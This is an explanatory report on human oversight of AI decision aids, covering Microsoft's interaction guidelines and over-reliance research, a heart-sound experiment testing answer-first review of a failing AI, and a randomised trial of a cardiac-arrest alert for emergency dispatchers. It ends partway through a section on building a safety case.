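Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) tested the guidelines with ordinary users in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. In a factorial survey, people respond to short descriptions that differ only in the features under study. They ran 18 of these surveys, one per guideline, with US participants from a crowdsourcing site.

Each participant read about two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione, one of which applied the guideline while the other violated it. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others read that both worked well only sometimes. All participants rated each product on seven-point scales for feelings (such as being in control), trust and perceived quality, then saw the descriptions side by side and chose one product.

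Two surveys failed because participants did not notice the intended difference. In the other 16, 87% of the 1,043 people in the analysis preferred the product that followed the guideline. The results for the guidelines most closely related to safe decisions were as follows.

| Guideline | What the compliant product did | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What it can do | Listed what a presentation coach would comment on | 86% |
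| 8. Dismissal | Had a button to hide unwanted slide designs | 92% |
| 9. Correction | Let users adjust a suggested layout | 93% |
| 10. In doubt | Offered several words instead of inserting one | 94% |
| 11. Why | Made an explanation of suggested charts available | 98% |

Guideline 2 is missing because its survey was one of the two that failed. The compliant product introduced slide designs with "Here are designs you might like", and the other replaced "might" with "will". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 saw no difference, and 20 noticed the word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product might perform. In the 2019 study, a practitioner had accepted very similar wording in the music app as a clear application of the guideline. An inspector looking for a hedge will notice wording that many users miss.

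The result for Guideline 11 is more worrying, because people trusted a product more when its description said an explanation was available, even though the description never showed one. Li and colleagues warn that users might trust a system just because it offers an explanation, however uninformative. They also found that some people trusted a blunt message ("You made a mistake") because they took it as a sign of confidence.

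None of the participants used a product or had to spot a wrong output, so the surveys don't show how often people would detect errors. Li and colleagues accept that reading a scenario is not an exact substitute for using a product, but they cite earlier research in which attitudes measured this way predicted behaviour. They chose office software because they thought experts should evaluate high-stakes products such as healthcare applications. The side-by-side comparison probably also inflated the preferences, because a missing button is much more obvious next to a product that has one.

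### Inspecting an assistant that drafts replies to complaints

Suppose a retailer gives its complaints staff an AI assistant that reads each complaint and drafts a reply. An employee checks the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. An inspector could check much of the assistant's interface against the guidelines by entering a few complaints, but this would leave a question unanswered about each guideline.

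| Guideline | The inspector can answer from the screen | Inspection cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2. How well it works | Does the screen state how often drafts contain errors, and of what kind? | Do employees check drafts more carefully because of it? |
| 10. Doing less when in doubt | Given a complaint that could mean two things, does the assistant ask which is meant? | Does it hold back on most of the real complaints it would misread? |
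| 11. Why | Does each draft link to the company rule behind it? | Do employees notice when the assistant has used the wrong rule? |

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle stopped working after six weeks. The draft refuses a refund because the 30-day return period has passed, and links to the returns policy. But the retailer has a separate policy for faulty goods that entitles this customer to a refund. A notice on the screen gives the error rate. The complaint is clear, so the assistant has no reason to ask a question, and the link correctly shows the rule it used. An inspector could pass the assistant on all three guidelines even if employees send wrong refusals like this one every day.

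Inspection is still worth doing first. It can find a missing link in minutes, and the company can then add the link before paying for a test with real staff, who couldn't use it otherwise. Amershi and colleagues estimated that their participants would need about an hour per product and paid them $50 to $70 in gift cards, so a company could afford to repeat the inspection after every major update. Nuclear plants similarly fix faults in their displays before crews enter the simulator.

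A clean result is weak evidence that employees catch errors. The 18 guidelines cover the product, not the retailer's decisions about how many complaints each employee must answer in an hour and whether refunds count against them. Product teams also choose which guidelines to apply, and Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page offers them a library of examples and a workbook for setting priorities. An inspector should therefore ask which guidelines the team left out and why.

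### Microsoft's guidance on over-reliance

Microsoft has since published advice that directly addresses the kettle problem. Its *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, by Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025), is for products that generate text from a reliable source, such as a company's own documents. Product teams first assess the risk by asking what mistakes the AI makes, how hard they are to detect, what harm follows if users accept them, and which users are most likely to do so. Microsoft notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect and that people new to a task are at greater risk.

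The team then works towards three goals. First, users should have a realistic idea of what the system does and where it fails, which Guidelines 1, 2 and 11 address. Second, the product should signal when to check an output, for instance by highlighting uncertain passages or asking the user to confirm. Third, checking should be easy. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived these goals from obstacles they had observed in several studies.

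Adding a notice is the simplest way to start on the first goal. Microsoft lists Copilot in PowerPoint, its AI assistant for making slides, as an example of Guideline 2 because new users see a notice that it can make mistakes and a reminder to verify results. But in her September 2024 talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu called such notices a "warning sticker strategy" and pointed out that they do not mention that an output may be incomplete. She also reported that people are generally not inclined to verify AI output. For the complaints assistant, a notice saying "drafts sometimes apply the wrong refund policy" would be more useful than "AI can make mistakes", because the employee would know what to look for.

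Microsoft accepts that inspection will not settle whether these measures work. It suggests heuristic evaluation for some questions, such as whether messages about how the AI works are easy to find and understand. To learn whether sources and explanations help people verify an output, it recommends usability testing that measures task accuracy, time and satisfaction. It recommends testing because remedies can backfire, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) had already concluded from about 50 research papers.

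*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger. It reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers came with explanations, people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself.

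The result for sources is encouraging, but Microsoft cautions that just seeing sources can make people trust an output more. Both could be true, because a link helps people who open it and may only reassure those who don't. A test of the complaints assistant should therefore record what employees sent and whether they opened the policy.

Explanations pose a harder problem, because it can look like an improvement when people rely more on every answer. Suppose the retailer tests two versions of the assistant on 200 drafts, 20 of them wrong, with these invented results.

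| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts caught | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right drafts rejected | 18 of 180 | 4 of 180 |
| Drafts judged correctly | 174 of 200 (87%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |

The version with explanations scores higher on task accuracy, but employees using it would accept 12 wrong drafts instead of 8. If a wrong refusal costs a customer the price of a kettle and a needless rejection takes two minutes of an employee's time, the retailer might well prefer the version with the lower score. Reporting only task accuracy would hide this tradeoff.

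Changing how people work with the AI can also go wrong. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, March 2026) reports a Microsoft field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Requiring some of them to follow a set procedure for using it in pairs was associated with lower-quality documents than letting people use it as they liked. The experiment did not directly test over-reliance, but it gives a retailer that plans to make its complaints staff check drafts in pairs good reason to try the procedure on a few teams first.

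## A heart-sound experiment: asking doctors to judge before they see the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an answer. Doctors were using it before researchers tried it with AI. Examples include checklists, "time-outs" in which a doctor pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and requirements that the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative.

The case for using a forcing step with AI comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People make most daily decisions the fast way because deliberate thinking takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people treat AI advice the same way. They form a general view of how good the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow it, without examining each recommendation. An explanation won't help them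 if they don't read it, and just having one may make the AI seem more competent. A forcing step should interrupt this habit in each case.

Asking people to answer first should also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads the AI's answer of "normal" before listening to a heart may listen for confirmation. If the doctor listens first and hears a murmur, they have a reason to question the AI.

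### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

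In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise. Other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one gave no AI help. Each person worked with two designs.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
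| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs found the ingredient more than three times as often as people who got the explanation immediately, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Across all the meals, forcing made no difference. The averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%), so forcing probably also made them doubt some good advice.

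People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Average liking and trust were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted their design less tended to do better on the meals the AI got wrong. The drop in liking was clearest among participants with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy demanding mental work. Their liking fell from 3.75 to 3.44, even though they benefited most from forcing.

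The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. It also used a low-stakes task and people with no special training.

### The heart-sound study

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the answer-first design on a medical task, with an AI that got worse as people used it. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors working under supervision, and 11 experienced physicians.

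Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, where on the chest the recording came from, and two graphs of the sound. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

The researchers edited the AI's recommendations by hand to control how often it was wrong. They divided the sounds into four blocks of ten, each with five normal and five abnormal sounds. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the first three blocks, it gave seven false alarms and missed three abnormal sounds. In the fourth block, the graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that the system was broken.

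The researchers randomly assigned 24 participants to each of two orders. In the AI-first order, participants saw the recommendation, listened to the sound as often as they liked, classified it and rated their confidence. In the answer-first order, they listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation. They could then replay the sound and change their answer. Everyone rated their trust in the AI after every fifth sound.

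The answer-first order provides a baseline because each participant first judges the same sound and graphs without a recommendation. The AI-first order can't provide one, since nobody knows what a participant who agreed with the AI would have answered alone. The baseline is imperfect, though, because by the twentieth sound a participant has seen 19 recommendations, which may have influenced how they listen.

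With the AI's help, participants classified 81.5% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58.3% in the last. In the answer-first group, the answers participants gave before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder sounds are unlikely to explain the fall.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy is the same as the detection rate. People who judged first caught 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and people who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6%. Random guessing would have caught 50%. Whenever someone who judged first switched to the AI's answer in this block, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

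Judging first therefore did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. The change in accuracy over the four blocks differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.037). For the last block alone, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. A large benefit in that block looks unlikely, but the true effect could range from roughly zero to serious harm.

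**Confidence and trust.** Participants in the answer-first group became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence had fallen significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI. This could explain why answering first gave so little protection, since people may be less likely to keep an answer they doubt.

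**Noticing the failure.** After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. The answer-first group was no better at noticing this than the other group (eight people in the answer-first group and ten in the other).

### Two ways to define success

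Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria for successful oversight. One is that people with the AI do better than the AI alone, and the other is that they do no worse than people alone. The table applies both criteria to each block.

| Block | AI alone | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No | Yes (no shortfall reported) |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
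| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | No |

Participants never met both criteria in the same block. In the first block they scored 81.5% with an AI that would have scored 90% alone, so they made more errors by rejecting correct recommendations than they fixed by rejecting wrong ones. To score that low, they must have rejected at least 9.5% of the correct recommendations.

The AI becomes easier to beat as it gets worse. In the last block, doctors would have needed only one right answer out of ten to beat it. A hospital that used only this criterion would have judged its oversight most successful when the AI was useless and doctors were missing about four errors in ten.

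The comparison with people alone is more informative when the AI is failing, because it shows whether patients would be better off without the system. It reveals little about whether the doctor adds anything when the AI works well. A hospital needs this comparison to decide whether to keep the AI, and the comparison with the AI alone to decide whether the doctor's review is worthwhile.

A hospital also needs to know how often the AI fails. Suppose doctors score 78% alone (an invented figure), 82% with a working AI and 58% with a broken one. They gain 4 points while it works and lose 20 while it is broken, so the AI improves their accuracy overall only if it works more than five-sixths of the time. If the hospital took two months to notice a failure, the AI would have to work normally for ten months to make up for the lost accuracy.

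### What the experiment leaves open

The blocks always came in the same order because the study simulated a system that gets worse. An AI that fails and then recovers might affect people differently. The failure was also unusually fast and complete. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and doctors would probably find these harder to notice. For example, an AI might miss murmurs only in recordings from one type of stethoscope. The simulated failure was also unusual because a participant who realised that the failed AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.

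The last block is hard to interpret because the sound and graphs stopped matching at the same time as the drop to 0%, so we can't tell which change produced the result. People also did worse with the AI than alone in the second and third blocks, where the sound and graphs matched, so that finding doesn't depend on the mismatch.

Participants worked in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and no vital signs, either of which might have helped them catch errors. They also had no competing work and could replay each sound as often as they liked, which probably made checking easier than it would be on a ward. The study found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians it could easily have missed one.

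### Do people and AI usually do worse together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people with AI, people alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper measured differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

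People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The average experiment would therefore meet Schlicker's criterion of doing no worse than people alone. The second comparison is stricter than her criterion of beating the AI, because people alone sometimes do better than the AI.

People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people at the task (*g* = −0.54), but they did better than either alone when people were better (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments.

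| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. The first heart-sound block fits the general pattern, because people using a good AI did worse than the AI alone. The later blocks contradict it. Participants were better than the AI in those blocks, so we would expect a gain based on the meta-analysis, but they did worse with the AI than on their own. This may be because they didn't know they were better. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and most of them never noticed the change.

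Newer AI does not seem to have changed the average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some studies, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. But almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis, so it is meaningful that both analyses found the same pattern.

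Two medical studies address the order of presentation more directly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Clinicians without AI scored 75% and the AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians did better with AI in either order, but not better than the AI alone. But the AI in this trial performed well, and judging first is supposed to help mainly when the AI is wrong.

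*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports how accurately people read X-rays and other images before and after seeing the AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. These people had also given their own answer first, but some still abandoned a correct one.

### Would doctors learn if they saw the outcomes?

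Participants in the heart-sound experiment were not told the right answer after each case. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who see what happens to their patients would discover a faulty AI for themselves. It reports two experiments with 223 people on a survey platform who said they worked as doctors.

Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it.

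| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants followed the labels and ended up believing them, and the first experiment shows how this can happen. Because participants treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered on average, compared with 48% of the other group. A doctor who compared recoveries between the two groups would think the AI was right, although the doctor's own choices had caused the difference. To find the error, the doctor would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

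This explanation doesn't fit the results for the useless drug, where 70% of patients recovered whatever their label or treatment. Participants gave the drug to only 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients, so they had plenty of untreated patients for comparison. They still rated the drug as moderately effective.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be reasonable when one knows nothing about the disease. Nobody told participants whether the AI was validated or experimental, and the platform relied on participants' own word that they were doctors. The label also always came first, so the experiments did not test whether an independent first judgement would have helped. They do suggest that feedback on outcomes can fail even when it is immediate.

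Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, are more hopeful about feedback. They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the outcome. When the AI explained its answers and participants got feedback, people working with AI tended to do better than whichever did best alone, the person or the AI (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

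Berger's result may be compatible with Vinas's. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations, and the doctors in Vinas's experiments had no explanation for the labels. Their feedback was also noisy, because a patient could recover or not by chance. Telling participants the right answer after each heart sound would give a much clearer signal, so the study would be worth repeating that way.

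### Why forcing helped with meals and not with heart sounds

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to think first helped compared with showing them explanations. But when the AI was wrong, people who had to think first still did far worse than people without AI (27% against 49%). Participants in the heart-sound study who had to think first also did worse with a failing AI than alone.

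The remaining difference may come from how easy it was to check the AI. In the meal task, participants could see from the photograph that the AI's list left out the rice, for example. In the heart-sound task, a participant who heard a murmur and then read "normal" could only listen to the same recording again. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit, in which forcing changes the effort. The answer-first order makes people form an opinion, but it doesn't make a disagreement with the AI easier to settle.

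*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises several other studies that fit this explanation. In one, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on them, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Someone who predicts violence can't check the prediction at the time. In another, more recent study, a forcing design did help. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution, which gave them something to check, than when they saw no explanation. But seeing the complete solution worked even better, so the benefit may have come from the information rather than the forcing.

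The AI's reputation may matter too. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had read an impressive accuracy figure for the AI, which gave them a reason to blame themselves when they disagreed with it. A researcher could test this by repeating the experiment without the figure, or by warning participants that the AI sometimes breaks down.

If checking is the problem, a hospital could require more of it when a doctor and the AI disagree. A doctor who wants to change a first answer to match the AI's might have to mark the part of the recording that changed their mind, or ask a colleague to listen. This resembles the second-look prompts that some radiologists receive. Schlicker and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would need its own trial, partly because it could also make doctors reject good advice.

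### Checking an answer-first rule in a hospital

An inspector checking an answer-first rule would try to see the AI's recommendation before entering an answer. The inspector would also look at how long doctors take to answer, because a doctor in a hurry may click anything to see the AI's opinion. If a doctor regularly answers before the recording could have finished, the software is collecting an answer first but the doctor isn't making the judgment the rule is meant to require.

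Although judging first did not improve decisions in the experiment, the rule may be worth keeping for a different reason. First answers give the hospital a continuous record of how often doctors disagree with the AI before they know what it recommends. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently of the AI. If *r* is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which they disagree is

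0.8(1 − *r*) + 0.2*r*.

At the experiment's four levels of reliability, that gives disagreement rates of 26%, 44%, 50% and 80%. A doctor who hears ten sounds would hardly notice the change from 26% to 44%, which is about two extra disagreements, but a hospital that pooled 300 first answers a week would see it almost immediately.

Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases. They add that answering before seeing the AI's answer may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes extra time. A hospital without enough time to do this for every patient could do it for a random sample and still track how often doctors and the AI disagree, provided that someone is responsible for reviewing the figures and has the authority to switch the AI off.

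## Emergency calls: a cardiac arrest alert and the safety case for using it

Unlike the doctors in the heart-sound experiment, who could replay a recording as often as they liked, an emergency dispatcher hears a call once and has a minute or two to work out whether the patient's heart has stopped. If it has, the dispatcher sends an ambulance and tells the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which involves pressing on the chest to keep blood moving. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on AI in clinical decisions, patients are unlikely to survive more than 15 minutes without CPR. Cardiac arrests account for less than 1% of calls to Copenhagen's emergency line, and dispatchers there used to miss about a quarter of them.

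The Danish company Corti built a system that converts the speech on an emergency call into text and estimates, second by second, the probability of a cardiac arrest. When the probability passes a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alert comes without reasons. The dispatcher therefore can't tell which words triggered it.

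### Comparing the model with dispatchers

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014. They used a national registry to identify the 918 cardiac arrests, then compared the model's results with what dispatchers had recognised at the time.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
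| Arrests recognised | 772 (84.1%) | 665 (72.4%) |
| Other calls wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Flagged calls that were arrests | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The model detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and detected them sooner, but about four in five of the calls it flagged were not cardiac arrests. The dispatchers' false alarms are harder to count, because the researchers had to search the call logs for words such as "lifeless".

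Dispatchers missed 117 of the arrests that the model flagged. The caller was at the patient's side in 67% of these calls, compared with 83% of the calls in which dispatchers recognised the arrest. Dispatchers recognised only 10 of the 146 arrests that the model missed. If they had also acted on every correct flag, the centre would have recognised 782 arrests, or 85% of the total. But no dispatcher saw an alert in this study, so it could not show how they would respond to one.

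### The randomised trial

The same centre then tried the alert on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019 (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). Each time the model flagged a possible arrest, the software randomly showed or hid the alert, and the calls with hidden alerts provided an unassisted baseline. Dispatchers could ignore an alert they saw, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

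The software randomised 5,242 calls. The researchers later excluded 4,588 of them, nearly all because the patient was not in cardiac arrest, leaving 654 real arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

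The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 percentage points better. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no good evidence of one.

### Why the alerts changed so little

The alert could not have improved recognition much, because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers usually recognise these anyway. In the 2014 recordings they had recognised 85% of them, and in the trial they recognised 90.5% with the alert hidden. Blomberg's team had based the trial's size on a difference of 10 percentage points, but even a perfect response to the alert could have added only 9.5.

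Dispatchers didn't achieve most of that 9.5-point gain either. They failed to recognise 22 arrests while the alert was on the screen, a false rejection rate of 6.9%. They were also hardly any faster, recognising an arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. This suggests most dispatchers kept questioning the caller until they were sure, as they would have without the alert.

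That may have been reasonable, since 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false. The whole centre had about five alerts on a typical day, of which only about one was correct. A dispatcher who sees mostly false alerts, with no explanation for them, has little reason to trust the next one. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, suggest both the false alerts and the limited room for improvement as possible explanations, but note that the trial did not investigate the cause.

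Training may have mattered too. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have taught dispatchers more about the system. They add that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests on other calls. Because the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, this would have improved recognition in the control group and hidden some of the alerts' benefit.

It isn't obvious that dispatchers should have obeyed every alert. The researchers calculated that if dispatchers in both groups had done so, they would have found 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. A service with ambulances to spare might accept this, since a missed arrest is often fatal, but one already short of ambulances might delay help for other patients. A higher threshold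 would reduce false alerts but also miss some of the arrests that only the model finds.

### Studying the work system in Wales

The Welsh Ambulance Service, which covers about 3 million people, became interested in the system after its head of research saw the Danish work at a conference. The service joined researchers in a project called ASSIST, funded by a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems. Sujan and colleagues planned 15 to 20 interviews with call operators, paramedics, managers, IT staff and others before anyone proposed using the system on live calls. Two of the people who wrote the plan worked for Corti.

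An example from Thailand shows why researchers might start this way, because a comparison of accuracy would have missed the problems that arose in clinics. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), describes a Google system that, in a retrospective study, detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists. In Thai clinics, poor lighting spoiled many photographs, and the system rejected images that people could still read. Nurses had to retake them, queues grew, and slow internet connections made the delays worse.

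The Welsh team used the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model to organise what it learned from interviews and observation. SEIPS describes a workplace as a set of interacting elements that together determine how people do the work, which in turn affects what happens to patients. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) list six elements in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, and the table applies them to the alert.

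| Element | In the call centre | A hazard to check for |
|---|---|---|
| People | Operators and callers | After many false alerts, operators stop responding to them |
| Tasks | Questioning callers, sending help, giving CPR instructions | An alert interrupts an important question |
| Tools and technology | Phones, dispatch software, the model | The servers fail and alerts stop |
| Organisation | Training, staffing, dispatch rules | Responses to false alerts leave too few ambulances |
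| Physical environment | Screens, noise, seating | An operator overlooks the alert on a crowded screen |
| External environment | Languages, laws, other services | The model misses arrests when callers speak Welsh |

Some of these hazards are hypothetical, but server failure has already happened. During the Copenhagen trial, the servers were too small and the model processed only 75% of the calls. The Welsh-language hazard comes from the project plan. Corti had trained the system on Danish, Swedish, and American and Australian English, and was still testing it on British English. So few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh that there may not be enough calls to train on.

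The elements also affect one another. If the model works badly in Welsh, operators who take Welsh calls will see more useless alerts and may start ignoring useful ones on English calls. The manager would then have to choose between retraining staff, turning the alert off for some calls, and asking Corti for a better model.

According to the University of York's *More than research*, the ambulance service had not deployed the system, and existing rules on sharing patient data did not allow practical deployment. The service's head of research still considered the project worthwhile because it had exposed these problems and would make later AI projects easier.

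This kind of study appears to be unusual. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstrator projects from the York programme, in areas such as hospitals, cars, ships, mines and farms. Only ASSIST used a method for understanding the wider work system. Many of the others consulted users or other interested people, and a few used hazard-analysis techniques that cover more than the algorithm. One project, on fruit-picking robots, scored the severity of several hazards, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether its team had considered the rest of the farm.

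Sujan worked on ASSIST and co-wrote the review, so he was partly judging his own project. The projects also had different aims, and researchers have less reason to interview staff when studying fire detection on board satellites than when studying emergency calls. Even so, a hospital or ambulance service can't assume that a supplier's safety work covers the workplace where its staff will use the product.

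### Eight principles for AI in healthcare

Sujan also led the white paper, which sets out eight human factors principles. All of them apply to the Copenhagen alert, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Principle | What it calls for | How the alert raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | AI should support people's understanding of what is happening | The alert showed a suspicion but not what had caused it |
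| Workload | Developers should assess whether AI adds work | Dispatchers had to deal with each false alert during a call |
| Automation bias | Design and training should guard against uncritical reliance | Dispatchers might relax when no alert appears |
| Explanation and trust | Users should be able to see and query the reasons | The system gave no reasons |
| Human-AI teaming | AI should behave like a good team member | The dispatcher could only accept or ignore the alert |
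| Training | Staff should keep their skills and know roughly how the AI works | The researchers wished they had taught dispatchers more |
| Relationships between staff and patients | Developers should consider how AI changes contact with patients | A dispatcher who is reading an alert may listen less closely to the caller |
| Ethical issues | AI should be fair and protect privacy | The system analyses private calls and may work worse in some languages |

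The trial raises most concern about workload, trust and training. It found no sign of over-reliance, but it could not measure the most dangerous kind because calls without an alert were never randomised. The model missed 15% of all arrests during the trial period. If dispatchers came to expect an alert for every arrest, they might question callers less carefully when none appeared. Skitka found this kind of omission error among students using a monitoring aid.

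The white paper's principles are good prompts for discussion, as intended, but they don't set pass marks. For example, CIEHF recommends explanations as a defence against automation bias, but explanations increased over-reliance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A developer who added explanations to the alert would still have to test whether dispatchers used them well.

### Building a safety case

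The Welsh team planned to gather its evidence in a safety case. The author of a safety case has to identify the risks of a particular use and show that the organisation has dealt with each of them well enough. British nuclear operators used safety cases first, and the railway, petrochemical and military sectors adopted them later. Two NHS standards for health software now call for a clinical safety case. Sujan and colleagues contrast safety cases with compliance, where people assume a product is safe because it meets a technical standard.

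The author starts with a claim, which for the Danish centre could be "Dispatchers respond safely to the cardiac arrest alert." The author then describes the context, meaning the conditions the claim depends on. The dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in handling emergency calls. They take calls in Danish, see the alert on their main screen, and may ignore it. The context should also name the model version and its threshold. If Corti changed either, the centre would need to check whether its evidence still applied.

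The argument divides the claim into smaller claims that would together make it true. A good way to find them is to ask what dispatchers must do about each hazard. The author then attaches evidence to each smaller claim. For the alert, the trial supports two of the five smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence from the trial | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
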